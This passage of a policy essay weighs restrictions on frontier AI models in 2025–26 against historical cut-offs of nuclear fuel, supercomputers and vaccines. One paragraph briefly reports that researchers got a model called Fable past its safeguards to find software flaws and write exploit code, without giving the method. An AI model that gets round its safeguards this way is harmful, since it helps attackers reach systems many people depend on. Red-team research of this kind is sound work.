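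A request can be as effective as an order, and it gives an outsider less to challenge. The Canadian employees' company had a letter it could contest in court, while a university in Jakarta waiting for GPT-5.6 would have had only a blog post. The White House's September request that American developers withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute worked similarly.

### The security case for restriction and a reply

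Mythos is the best argument for restricting a model. Britain's institute found that Mythos solved 73% of a set of expert hacking challenges that no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human professional about 20 hours. Such a model helps attackers as much as defenders, so a limited release gives defenders time to fix their software first. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months.

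Each extra user also creates another way for the model to leak, which is a good reason to keep the list of users short. ThePrint cites a Bloomberg report that unauthorised people accessed Mythos through an outside vendor on the day it was announced.

The security argument doesn't explain why the list was so American. Anthropic chose most of the June partners because a successful attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. India's payment system easily meets that standard, yet its operator was not in the first group. There are innocent explanations for this. Anthropic may have found it quicker to vet companies near its offices, and India runs on a lot of American software that the first partners were already repairing. But someone in India could fully accept the security argument and still object to the choice of partners.

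The security case for the June order was weaker, at least on the public evidence. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government's testers agreed that Fable's safeguards were extremely strong, and an attacker who could use Kimi would have gained little from the method Amazon reported. Officials may have had other, unpublished evidence.

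*The Open-Weight Paradox* objects more generally that restriction can move risky activity out of sight. The paper, whose author advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, expects people who lose access to use unapproved tools, rely more heavily on foreign clouds, or switch to suppliers outside Western regulation. Authorities can then see less of what those people do. The paper does not defend complete openness, but it expects a restriction to work better if governments pair it with a supervised alternative, such as subsidised computing time on a monitored cloud.

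Its evidence for this shift is mixed. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. This shows that some buyers evade controls, but not what a university in Ghana would do, since it could probably buy the chips legally. A 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity managers found that 69% knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden AI tools. Those employees were evading their employers' rules, and many may have been using ordinary American chatbots. The paper also cites the more than two million models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, but people would download free models even if nobody restricted the paid ones.

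The banks in the Risk.net article come closer to the paper's prediction because they reacted to an actual cut-off. However, they were adding suppliers rather than moving to unsupervised ones, and a bank remains under its own regulator whichever model it uses. By themselves, restrictions as short as those of 2026 probably push few people towards Chinese suppliers, but a lasting restriction could push many more, since the alternatives keep improving.

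### Cryptography findings withheld in December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, the only government mentioned in the statement, and were consulting it closely on what to disclose and when.

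The companies did publish the remedy, which is to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards that rely on different mathematics and don't have these weaknesses. A central bank in Nairobi can act on that advice without knowing more. But it has to replace many systems with a limited staff, and it would help to know which ones use the weakest methods so it could start with those. The US government has better information for setting its priorities.

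This kind of secrecy has a strong justification. An attacker who knew the method could use it against everyone who had not yet switched, and organisations with little money will probably switch last. Publishing everything at once could therefore hurt poorer countries the most. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended, and few health ministries could move that quickly.

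Withheld findings still create dependence that owning chips or downloading models does little to reduce. A Kenyan cryptographer cannot check how serious the weaknesses are and has to trust two American companies and their government. The companies could reduce this dependence without publishing the method, for example by confidentially briefing other governments' security agencies. They have also set no date for releasing the details, so outsiders cannot tell whether the secrecy will last months or years.

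### How common cut-offs are

| Case | Who acted | Who went without | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule, 2025 | US Commerce Department | Nobody, because the quotas never took effect | No time |
| Nayara Energy, July 2025 | Microsoft, after EU sanctions | One Indian refiner | About a week |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic | Everyone outside a list of partners | Eight weeks until the list reportedly included India |
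| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US Commerce Department | All users | 19 days, or 14 for some US organisations |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | OpenAI, at the US government's request | Everyone outside a small group | 13 days |
| Britain's AI Security Institute, September 2026 | American developers, at the White House's request | One government tester | 17 days |
| Cryptography findings, December 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | The public and possibly other governments | No end date |

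Like most such lists, this one contains only failures, delays and threats. Cloud and AI companies don't publish how many foreign customers they have or how many they cut off, so nobody can calculate the rate of cutoffs. It must be low on any given day, given how many people use these services. Some relationships grew. For example, Anthropic agreed to supply Claude to 50,000 employees of the Indian company Tata Consultancy Services.

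However, counting uninterrupted accounts would understate the risk. The June letter cut off every user of two models at once. Accounts at one American company all depend on the same few decisions in Washington, so a million uninterrupted accounts are not a million separate pieces of evidence. An institute deciding whether renting is worth the risk can learn more from the number of times a government has intervened than from the number of contracts that ran smoothly.

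The US government intervened in access to frontier models three times between June and September 2026, and Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for the June order. An institute that averages over the years since ChatGPT appeared in 2022 will estimate a much lower risk of losing access than one that looks only at 2026. The higher estimate seems more relevant if governments keep finding new models dangerous, but three interventions are too few to establish a rate. The interventions were also short. A two-week interruption disrupts most research projects far less than a permanent one, but nobody yet knows whether a future order would end as quickly.

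The list probably also leaves out small cut-offs. Newspapers covered cases involving a refinery, several banks and a model with hundreds of millions of users, but they would be unlikely to notice an AI company rejecting the payment card of a doctoral student in Khartoum. The reports name no safety researcher in the Global South who had to abandon a project, and it is hard to tell whether that is because none did or because nobody asked. A survey could find out by asking researchers to list every foreign service they had used in the past five years, including the ones that never failed.

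## Historical cases: nuclear fuel and supercomputers withheld

The AI restrictions of 2025 and 2026 are too recent to show how a country treats a supplier years after a cut-off. India's dealings with the United States over reactor fuel and supercomputers span several decades, and many of the official records are now public. The records support the claim that foreign suppliers are unreliable better than the claim that a country will build what others refuse to sell it, though people often cite these cases as proof of both.

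### American fuel for Tarapur

The Tarapur Atomic Power Station, north of Mumbai, has two American reactors that run on enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the kind that splits easily, and an enrichment plant has to raise that share to a few per cent before these reactors can use it. India did not produce enriched uranium, and its other nuclear power stations used designs that didn't need it.

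France had offered India reactors without safeguards, which are the inspections and records that show whether anyone is diverting nuclear material to weapons. According to the historical study *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion*, India chose partly safeguarded American reactors instead because they came with a favourable loan.

The United States and India signed their agreement on 8 August 1963, and it ran for thirty years from that October. The United States promised to sell India all the enriched uranium Tarapur needed, and India promised to use no other. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out nuclear inspections, published the text in *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1971). One article makes exports of equipment "subject to applicable laws" in both countries, but the article on fuel contains no such condition.

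On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which it described as peaceful. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) traces the plutonium to a Canadian research reactor that used American heavy water, not to Tarapur. India had agreed in 1956 to use the heavy water for peaceful purposes. Schneider's diplomatic cable *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974), sent on the day of the test, noted that the United States had told India in 1970 that it would not accept any nuclear explosive as peaceful, and that India disagreed. Schneider saw no deception in what Indian officials had said about their plans.

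The United States suspended fuel shipments until India promised again not to use the fuel in bombs. Myron Kratzer, then a State Department official, recalled that India had already promised this and that people wanted "a certain icing on the cake". His account is in ADST's *The NPT and the Aftermath of India's Nuclear Test, May 1974* (2015), a set of interviews with American officials. Shipments resumed, but each now needed a licence from the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which the president could not order to approve an export.

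Congress changed the terms in March 1978 with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act. After a two-year grace period, a country not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state could buy American reactor fuel only if it accepted international inspections of all its peaceful nuclear facilities. The 1963 agreement had required inspections only at Tarapur and wherever its fuel went, and India refused to open its other facilities to inspectors. Dean Rust, who worked on the negotiations that followed, told ADST that the United States also had to reopen its agreements with Australia, Canada, Japan, Norway and Colombia, among others.

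The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission split 2–2 over a shipment of nuclear fuel to India in April 1978, and President Carter authorised it himself. He called the fuel "an existing commitment" in his message to Congress, published by The American Presidency Project as *Export of Special Nuclear Material to India*. In May 1980 the commission voted 4–0 to refuse two more shipments, and Carter overruled it. The House of Representatives voted 298 to 98 to block him, but the Senate let the shipments through by 48 to 46, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Both chambers had to object to stop the shipments, so two senators changing their votes could have blocked them.

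Only one of the two shipments had arrived by April 1981. That month, American officials told an Indian delegation that there was no hope of further fuel under US law and suggested ending the agreement by consent. India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, reported this to parliament in the Lok Sabha's *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981).

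### Who broke the agreement

Rao put the Indian view most clearly in October 1982, in the Rajya Sabha's *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982). He argued that a law passed in 1978 could not affect an agreement made in 1963, so the United States owed India fuel until 1993. An earlier prime minister, Morarji Desai, had been more cautious. In the Lok Sabha's *Reported Decision of United States to Put Off Release of Enriched Uranium* (1978), he said that India's own explosion had caused the trouble but did not justify breaking the agreement. He also accepted that the United States had to follow its own licensing procedure, and said that late deliveries were not yet a breach.

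The American government was divided over whether to ship the fuel. Carter (1980), in *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*, wanted to ship it, partly because India might otherwise claim that the United States had broken the agreement and consider itself free to reprocess Tarapur's used fuel to extract the plutonium. Victor Gilinsky, one of the regulators who refused the licences, saw the same risk as a form of pressure. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (1980), he wrote that India held "hostage" 200 tons of used fuel containing more than a ton of plutonium.

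Some Americans thought India was the party in breach. The Wisconsin Project, a Washington group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, made this case in 1984 in *Tarapur: A Brief for the United States*. India maintained that after 1993 it could use the plutonium for any purpose, including weapons. The group said this position already violated India's promises, and it urged Washington to have France suspend its deliveries until India backed down.

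India has the better case on the fuel. In the 1963 agreement, the United States promised to supply all the fuel Tarapur needed and did not require India to open its other facilities to inspection, yet the commission refused the licences mainly because India had not done so. The American complaint about the 1974 test was serious, but it concerned heavy water supplied under a different agreement. The promise could fail without bad faith by either government. Carter tried to keep it, but a regulator and a Congress with their own legal powers made that nearly impossible.

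### The replacement suppliers

In July 1982 the United States proposed that France supply the fuel under the 1963 agreement. A member of parliament asked Rao why India should rely on France, which had failed to deliver fuel for another Indian reactor. Rao replied that the question was "not of comparative history" but of getting over a particular difficulty. But he told the Rajya Sabha that he would drop the deal if France insisted on safeguards after 1993.

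French fuel arrived in May 1983 and kept coming for ten years. When France announced that it would stop, some Indian officials suspected a ploy to make India sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993). The treaty bars all but five countries from having nuclear weapons. China reportedly supplied 30 tonnes in 1994–95. Russia sent 50 tonnes in 2001 and announced another delivery in March 2006, as the Indian magazine Frontline reported. The United States objected to both Russian deals.

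According to the Embassy of India (2006), India had asked the United States first in 2006, but American law still prohibited the sale. Congress allowed an exception that December, and a new nuclear agreement between the two countries took effect in December 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. India was thus willing to buy from the United States again, a generation after losing its American fuel supply.

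Tarapur comes close to testing whether history or cost is the better explanation, because India received useful offers from a supplier with a bad record. India repeatedly accepted such offers but refused conditions attached to them. Desai said in 1978 that he could have had a copious supply of fuel at once by signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that he would rather close the plant. Politicians have an incentive to sound defiant in parliament, but later Indian governments didn't sign the treaty either.

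Desai reported that the delays had already reduced Tarapur's output in 1978. But the reactors were still running in 2006, after four countries had supplied them with fuel.

### The weather computer

In the mid-1980s India asked for the XMP-24, a two-processor supercomputer made by the American company Cray Research, to use for monsoon research. Washington considered it, for security reasons, too sophisticated to sell to India. On 9 October 1987 the two governments agreed on the single-processor XMP-14 instead, for about $20 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*.

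A month later, an Indian minister told parliament that the two models used identical processors and that the smaller one met India's needs (Rajya Sabha, *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A*, 1987). His answer makes clear that India got the same technology in a smaller quantity, though a government that had just settled for less would be expected to defend the purchase. The national weather forecasting centre, NCMRWF, dates the machine's dedication to 25 March 1989.

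The sale came with strict conditions. *Fray over Cray*, a 1996 article by Martin and Raghuram in an Indian environmental magazine, reports that the computer stayed under direct American security until 1994 and that the United States barred its use in space and nuclear research. The Times of India reported in May 1992 that the centre had turned away scientists who wanted to run urgent calculations for a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. The newspaper blamed "American highhandedness". The scientists' requests also show that Washington had good reason to expect military users.

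Negotiations to sell India a second Cray, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, failed. Cray built the $10 million machine around 1990, but American officials spent two years arguing over how to keep it from weapons designers. *Unable to Buy a Cray, India Builds Its Own Supercomputers* (Halan, 1993) reports that they proposed stationing Cray employees at the institute and that India refused. India withdrew in December 1992. By the following March, the computer was still in Cray's factory, where engineers used it to test spare parts. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993), in the Washington Post, reports that no other customer wanted it because its technology was 11 years old.

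### Whether denial produced PARAM

In Auerbach's account, which people still repeat, India grew tired of licensing disputes and built its own supercomputer, PARAM, within three years for $10 million, the price of the undelivered Cray. The latest model was 28 times as powerful as the Cray India had agreed to buy, and a PARAM could cost as little as $350,000.

India had already decided to build a supercomputer in 1987, and it set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) to do it in August 1988, according to the UN's industrial development agency, UNIDO. Both steps came before the weather Cray arrived and well before the Bangalore deal collapsed. UNIDO attributes the decision to delays in getting the weather Cray and a firm belief that Indian engineers could do the work. A senior Indian official later said in Computerworld's *India agency offers build-to-order supercomputer*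 that American export controls were "at the top of our mind". So the restrictions probably helped C-DAC get its money, but India might have built something similar without them. India also had the weather Cray from March 1989, while C-DAC was still building the first PARAM.

The figure of 28 compares peak speeds. According to Halan, the PARAM 8600 had 256 parallel processors and a reported peak of 6 billion operations a second. A twenty-eighth of that is about 214 million, roughly the peak of one Cray processor of the time. PARAM reached its peak only when programmers could divide a problem so that all the processors stayed busy, which is difficult in weather forecasting because the weather in each place depends on the weather around it.

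People involved disagreed about how well PARAM ran the weather centre's forecasting program. Lokesh Bhasin, who had helped adapt the program, told Martin and Raghuram that the results were inexact and the performance unstable. Vijay Bhatkar, the head of C-DAC, replied that the program had been written for a Cray and that PARAM had still met the benchmarks. Neither man was neutral, since C-DAC had built PARAM and Bhasin had moved to Cray's parent company. But India's main nuclear research centre, which had its own parallel computers, also said it would need a Cray for high-speed jobs.

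PARAM was cheap to buy but expensive to develop. *High tech competition* (Down To Earth, 1993) reports that C-DAC spent 370 million rupees and 300 person-years on the first one, while an advanced Cray cost up to 300 million rupees. A country that needed one supercomputer would have saved money by buying the Cray, if it could get one. Developing PARAM made more financial sense if C-DAC could sell many copies, and by 1996 it had sold 30. Martin and Raghuram say four of these went abroad, but Auerbach had listed at least five foreign buyers three years earlier, so popular claims about exports warrant caution.

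The processors came from abroad. The PARAM 8000 used chips from Inmos, a British company. The 8600 added chips from Intel, and the PARAM 9000 used chips from Sun Microsystems, both American companies. C-DAC connected the processors and wrote the software that made them work together, which took real expertise. India no longer had to accept Cray's guards, but the US government could still restrict its access to the parts.

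In February 1998 the United States cut the computing power that India and about 50 other countries could import to less than a third of the previous limit. Sun had shipped the chips for C-DAC's PARAM 10000 only a few weeks earlier, according to Outlook's *100,000,000,000 Barks And Bytes*. C-DAC had delayed its order because chips were improving so quickly that waiting bought twice the power for the same money. An engineer there called it a gamble. The Takshashila Institution's *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (2026) treats technology denial as a continuing contest in which both sides adapt, which describes PARAM better than a story about a single refusal that led to success.

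Indian scientists went back to Cray once they could. By 1996 the weather centre was planning to buy another Cray. The physicist C. K. Raju, formerly of C-DAC, warned that Indian laboratories would then neglect their own machines and that the United States could refuse them the next model. In January 2018 India's two fastest computers were both Crays used for weather and climate research, as Feldman (2018) reported in *India Installs Multi-Petaflop Supercomputers at Two Weather and Climate Centers*. The weather centre's latest machine comes from the French company Bull and has American AMD processors, according to TOP500's *Arunika*. Memory of the restrictions did not stop these scientists from buying foreign computers, but it gave India a reason to keep C-DAC going.

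### Guaranteed fuel and the bank in Kazakhstan

A country that fears a fuel cut-off has a good reason to build its own enrichment plant, but other governments can reasonably worry because the same plant can enrich uranium to the level needed for bombs. A credible guarantee of foreign fuel could ease both concerns. This idea goes back at least to Carter (1980), whose *Nuclear Nonproliferation Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report* listed work on an "international nuclear fuel regime".

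The idea returned in the 2000s. In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers guarantee fuel to countries that renounced enrichment and reprocessing. In 2006 six supplier governments, including the United States, Russia and France, offered backup supplies to countries that chose not to run enrichment or reprocessing plants.

Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, objected. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, which they read as including enrichment. They feared the offer would permanently divide the world into countries that sold fuel and countries that had to buy it. Suspicion of suppliers acting together predated the offer. Rust told ADST that the main group of nuclear exporters had met largely in secret for its first 18 months because it expected developing countries to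 call it a cartel.

Most of the objectors had no enrichment plant and no plans for one, so the condition would have made little difference to them at the time. But the option to enrich was valuable even if they never used it, because a buyer that could one day make its own fuel has some bargaining power over price and terms. A buyer that has promised never to do so must trust its suppliers' future governments, and Tarapur had shown how much those could change in fifteen years. Some countries accepted the trade anyway. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, and secured a right to reopen the terms if Washington later gave a neighbour a better deal.

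A different proposal avoided the condition. In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, offered the IAEA $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett to buy a reserve of enriched uranium, if governments contributed another $100 million. The United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Norway provided most of that $100 million.

The IAEA owns this reserve, known as a fuel bank. A country can apply if exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply and it cannot buy fuel on the market or from another government. It must also accept IAEA inspections of all its peaceful nuclear facilities and have no unresolved inspection problems. A country that qualifies pays the market price in advance, the IAEA delivers the uranium, and a manufacturer turns it into fuel rods. The IAEA then uses the money to refill the bank.

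The IAEA's governing board approved the bank in December 2010 by 28 votes to none. Six countries abstained, including Argentina, Brazil and South Africa. Under its terms, members keep their right to develop their own enrichment, which made the bank acceptable to many countries that had opposed the earlier offers. The bank can therefore make enrichment less attractive but cannot prevent it.

Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, offered to host the bank and signed an agreement with the IAEA in August 2015. The storage building opened two years later, and the last uranium arrived in December 2019. The bank holds about 90 tonnes, enough to load one large reactor fully. Because Kazakhstan is landlocked, the IAEA also needed transit agreements with Russia and China, so a buyer that is no longer subject to one supplier's laws may still need a transit country's permission to receive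 the fuel.

No country is known to have drawn on the bank, so nobody has seen whether the IAEA would deliver quickly during a political crisis. The lack of use doesn't make the bank a failure, because its rules make it a last resort and the ordinary fuel market has usually worked.

The bank would not have helped India in 1980, because it requires inspections of all a country's facilities. India had refused these inspections, which the 1978 American law also required. The bank protects a country only if it meets the suppliers' conditions and loses its fuel for a reason other than a dispute over them.

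### From uranium to chips

In the Tarapur case, the buyer had a written promise and the seller's president wanted to keep it, but a later law overrode it. Tarapur kept running because other governments were willing to supply fuel. A later law could also override a Nairobi university's ten-year contract for American computing time, as the chip and model controls of 2025 and 2026 suggest.

The fuel offers suggest that an offer's conditions matter as much as its generosity. More countries would probably agree to use a shared computing reserve if they did not have to give up building data centres or using Chinese models. This inference rests on one industry, and the Emirates' decision shows that a good enough offer can persuade some buyers to accept such a condition.

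Weapons are the most important difference between the two fields. Tarapur's used fuel contained material for bombs, and American officials were deciding whether to supply a country that had just exploded a nuclear device. Testing a chatbot's answers in Kiswahili poses no comparable danger. Research on models that can break into computer networks is a closer parallel, because a supplier has a stronger reason to choose its customers.

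Unlike rented computing, nuclear fuel can also be stockpiled. When the regulators refused the licences in May 1980, India had enough fuel to last until early 1983, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so it had more than two years to find another supplier. A laboratory that rents chips may have to stop work the day it loses access. A laboratory that owns chips or has downloaded a model's weights is in a better position than India was, because it can keep using them without running out.

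A bank of spare chips would age much faster than a bank of uranium. The market for the Bangalore Cray disappeared in about three years, though no one had used the machine. A computing reserve would therefore need regular replacement, or would have to be made up of promised time on machines already in use. Those promises would be vulnerable to the same kind of legal changes as the Tarapur contract.

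Researchers can switch suppliers more easily than India could for its Tarapur reactors. The reactors needed enriched uranium, and the 1963 agreement barred India from buying it from anyone but the United States. Few cloud contracts forbid customers to rent from a competitor, and much AI software runs on several companies' machines. But India's used fuel gave the United States a reason to keep supplying the reactors, and most AI customers lack that kind of leverage. An AI company would lose little by cutting off a small university, for example.

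These cases are also unusual because India could find substitutes. It had many nuclear and computer scientists, a big domestic market and several powers that wanted its friendship. A smaller country that lost the same supplies might have gone without, leaving journalists no homegrown substitute like PARAM to write about. Egypt is one example. In the summer of 1974 the United States negotiated agreements to sell power reactors to Egypt and Israel, but according to Rust the sales never happened, because Washington tightened its rules after India's test.

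These cases also leave out uneventful sales. Rust wrote official assessments for 15 to 20 nuclear agreements after the 1978 law, and few people outside the field remember any of those agreements.

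## Historical cases: virus samples, vaccines and the return for sharing

India asked richer countries for fuel and computers. In flu research, richer countries also need something from poorer ones, because new flu viruses circulate mainly in Asia, while many of the companies that make vaccines from them are in the industrialised world. AI risk research is similarly divided when someone in Nairobi or Chennai finds a fault in a California company's model. Benefit-sharing requires that those who supply data or samples receive part of what others make from them. The flu negotiations are the longest attempt to apply that rule to evidence of danger.

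### Indonesia and the H5N1 samples

For decades, countries sent free flu samples to a network of laboratories that the World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates. The laboratories tracked how the viruses were changing and passed suitable strains to vaccine makers. In 2005 the H5N1 bird flu virus spread from poultry to people in Indonesia, and WHO's laboratories badly wanted samples. *Better Pandemic Influenza Preparedness through Adjuvant Technology Transfer* puts the fatality rate there at 50% to 70%.

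Towards the end of 2006, Indonesia stopped sending virus samples to WHO. The legal scholar Fidler reports in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (2008) that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from a strain Indonesia had given to WHO. WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared H5N1 samples without the consent of the countries that supplied them. The virologist Peiris recalls in *One world, one health* that the vaccine was too expensive for Indonesia to use. Indonesia objected that poorer countries gave samples for free and companies turned them into patented products those countries could not afford.

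Indonesia had no clear legal duty to share virus samples. The network relied on custom rather than a treaty, and the 1969 international health regulations, then in force, did not cover flu. New regulations took effect on 15 June 2007 and required governments to give WHO "public health information" about serious outbreaks. The United States argued that this included virus samples, to be shared without preconditions. Fidler sets out both this reading and the possible counterargument that a virus sample is not information.

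Indonesia borrowed its main argument from the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty that recognises each country's control over its genetic resources and lets it set terms for their use. Fidler thinks the treaty fits viruses badly. It was meant to stop companies from profiting from plants and other resources that local people had protected and cultivated for generations, whereas H5N1 was a virus that nobody in Indonesia had cultivated and everyone wanted to eliminate.

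The strongest objection was that the refusal endangered everyone. Without samples from one of the worst-hit countries, laboratories could not tell whether the virus was adapting to people or whether existing tests still detected it. The American delegation told WHO's members that withholding viruses "greatly threatens global public health". H5N1 didn't cause a pandemic, so the refusal created a risk rather than a known number of deaths. But if the virus had begun to spread easily between people in Java in mid-2007, the delay would have led to deaths, probably among Indonesians first.

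In March 2007 the United States and Japan agreed to give six developing countries, including Indonesia, a total of $18 million towards vaccine production and a stockpile, but this did not end the dispute. The offer may have failed because it was small, averaging $3 million per country, or because Indonesia wanted a rule rather than a gift. On 23 May the World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, passed a resolution calling for timely sharing of viruses and fair sharing of the benefits. Indonesia resumed some sharing in the second week of September, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, although the basic disagreement remained.

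Horby, another researcher interviewed alongside Peiris, thinks the refusal did good because it forced people to consider who benefits from research. It certainly put the subject on WHO's agenda, but a second event probably helped produce an agreement. In 2009 a different flu virus, H1N1, caused a pandemic, and rich countries secured most of the vaccine by ordering it in advance. Fidler's later article, *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines*, reported that the talks Indonesia had provoked still hadn't produced an agreement by then. WHO's members reached one in 2011, more than four years after Indonesia's refusal.

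### How the 2011 flu framework works

All 194 WHO member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework on 24 May 2011, according to WHO's *Influenza* (2024). The framework covers only flu viruses that could cause a human pandemic, not seasonal ones.

A country that finds such a virus is expected to send live samples quickly to one of WHO's specialised laboratories, along with the clinical information needed to judge the risk. It may also give the virus to anyone else, as long as it gives priority to supplying WHO's laboratories. An electronic system tracks each sample into, through and out of the network. The laboratories report their findings to the country that sent the sample, and provide vaccine strains on equal terms to any manufacturer or member country that asks.

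One standard contract covers transfers between the network's own laboratories. An outsider that receives samples, such as a vaccine company, signs a different contract with WHO that sets out what it will give in return. Vaccine makers typically agree either to donate at least 10% of their output during a flu pandemic or to reserve at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices (Hampton, Eccleston-Turner and colleagues, *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty*, 2023). A company that has promised 10% must hand over ten of every hundred doses as it makes them, without filling its other orders first. WHO then distributes the doses according to risk and need, giving priority to affected developing countries.

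Companies that use the network also owe WHO an annual payment. The framework's text, published by WHO, sets the combined total at half the network's running costs, which were about $56.5 million in 2010, so the companies' share was roughly $28 million. The framework requires much less of companies in other areas. Governments should "urge" them to charge poorer countries lower prices, and a company "may" license its technology royalty-free to a manufacturer in a developing country.

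| Benefit | What companies owe | What WHO had secured by 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Half the network's running costs each year from 2012 | Over $350 million |
| Vaccines | A share of output during a flu pandemic, typically 10% or more | Contracts for about 11% of expected world output |
| Antiviral drugs | An agreed share of future output | Up to 5 million courses of treatment |
| Test kits | An agreed quantity | 250,000 kits |

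The totals in the last column come from WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*. At $28 million a year from 2012 to 2025, companies would have owed about $392 million, and they have paid roughly nine-tenths of that. That is a good record for a payment that *Balancing Innovation and Equity* describes as not obligatory. The same article reports some frustration among industry representatives, who feel that WHO gives too little weight to their views on how to spend the money. The PIP Framework lets the payment rise with the network's costs, but WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution* still puts it at $28 million a year, which buys less than it did in 2012.

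Most of the money goes to preparation in countries with weak health systems. Rawlings, Kim and Huvos (2026), in *Equity and Pandemic Influenza Vaccine Response*, report that 47 of 48 countries whose medicine regulators received help under the framework later licensed at least one COVID-19 vaccine. All three work for WHO, and they give no figure for countries without that help, so it is hard to judge how much difference the help made. Still, the payments have brought some benefit even though no flu pandemic has occurred since 2011.

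The vaccine promises are untested for the same reason. Rawlings and colleagues estimate that 17 contracts would give WHO at most about 940 million doses in the first year of production. That is enough for about one person in nine worldwide, or half as many if people need two doses. The contracts are also subject to national export rules, so a government that forbids exports may prevent a company on its territory from delivering, however clear the contract is.

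Another weakness of the framework, which its negotiators could partly foresee, is that its definition of biological materials excludes genetic sequences, according to *Navigating the policy landscape*. Transfers of sequence data therefore aren't handled under the same contracts as transfers of samples. A company that can design a vaccine from a sequence in a public database may never need the virus sample that would oblige it to sign. *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* also raises doubts about WHO's bargaining power, which has turned out weaker than negotiators expected.

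### COVAX

The flu framework didn't apply to COVID-19, so governments had to improvise. In 2020 WHO, the vaccine alliance Gavi and the research funder CEPI set up COVAX, a fund to buy vaccines for the whole world. Richer participants would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for those going to 92 poorer economies. Buying together was meant to give small countries the bargaining power of large ones and spread the risk that any one vaccine might fail. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, organised much of the delivery.

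COVAX aimed to deliver two billion vaccine doses by the end of 2021 but had delivered less than half of them by then, reaching its billionth dose only in mid-January 2022. Rawlings and colleagues report that high-income countries fully vaccinated 70% of their people within twelve months of vaccines becoming available, while low-income countries fully vaccinated 4%.

Advance purchases were the first cause of the shortfall. Wealthy governments signed contracts directly with manufacturers in 2020, before anyone knew which vaccines would work, and some ordered several doses per person. COVAX raised its money more slowly, so its orders came after theirs. Any government with the money would have been tempted to do the same, since its own voters were dying, but together these purchases left little early supply for anyone else.

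Export restrictions made the delay worse. COVAX had counted on the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, for much of its early supply. When infections surged in India in March 2021, the Indian government held back exports for domestic use, and deliveries to COVAX did not resume until late November. Some high-income countries also restricted exports, and Rawlings and colleagues blame those restrictions, but India's hurt COVAX most, and India is a lower-middle-income country with a long record of supplying medicines to the poor. A supplier in the Global South is therefore not automatically safer. COVAX had a contract, as India had for Tarapur's fuel, but in both cases a government's decision overrode it.

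By late 2021 supply had improved, and the main difficulty was using the doses. Many were donations that arrived at short notice and close to their expiry dates, in countries without enough refrigerators or health workers to use them quickly. UNICEF said that poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses in December 2021, mostly for this reason. A health ministry offered a large shipment weeks from expiry had good practical reasons to refuse it, so the refusals don't show that Africans didn't want vaccines. Donated computing time could go unused in the same way. A university given a million dollars of cloud credits that expire in three months may not have the staff or data ready to use them.

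Sharing vaccines more equally might have helped rich countries too. One model that Rawlings and colleagues cite estimates that equal distribution would have reduced infections in the first six months by 25.9% in low-income countries, 12.6% in lower-middle-income countries and 15% in high-income countries. These figures are for infections, not deaths, and rich countries have more old people, who needed early doses most, so a government could believe the model and still vaccinate its own pensioners first.

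### The Omicron travel bans

South African scientists announced a new coronavirus variant on 25 November 2021, and WHO named it Omicron the next day. Within about a day of the announcement, Britain was suspending flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours, and the United States had announced restrictions on travellers from eight southern African countries. Several of those countries had not reported a case, while Belgium, which had reported one, was on neither list. Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so the variant was already in Europe when South Africa reported it.

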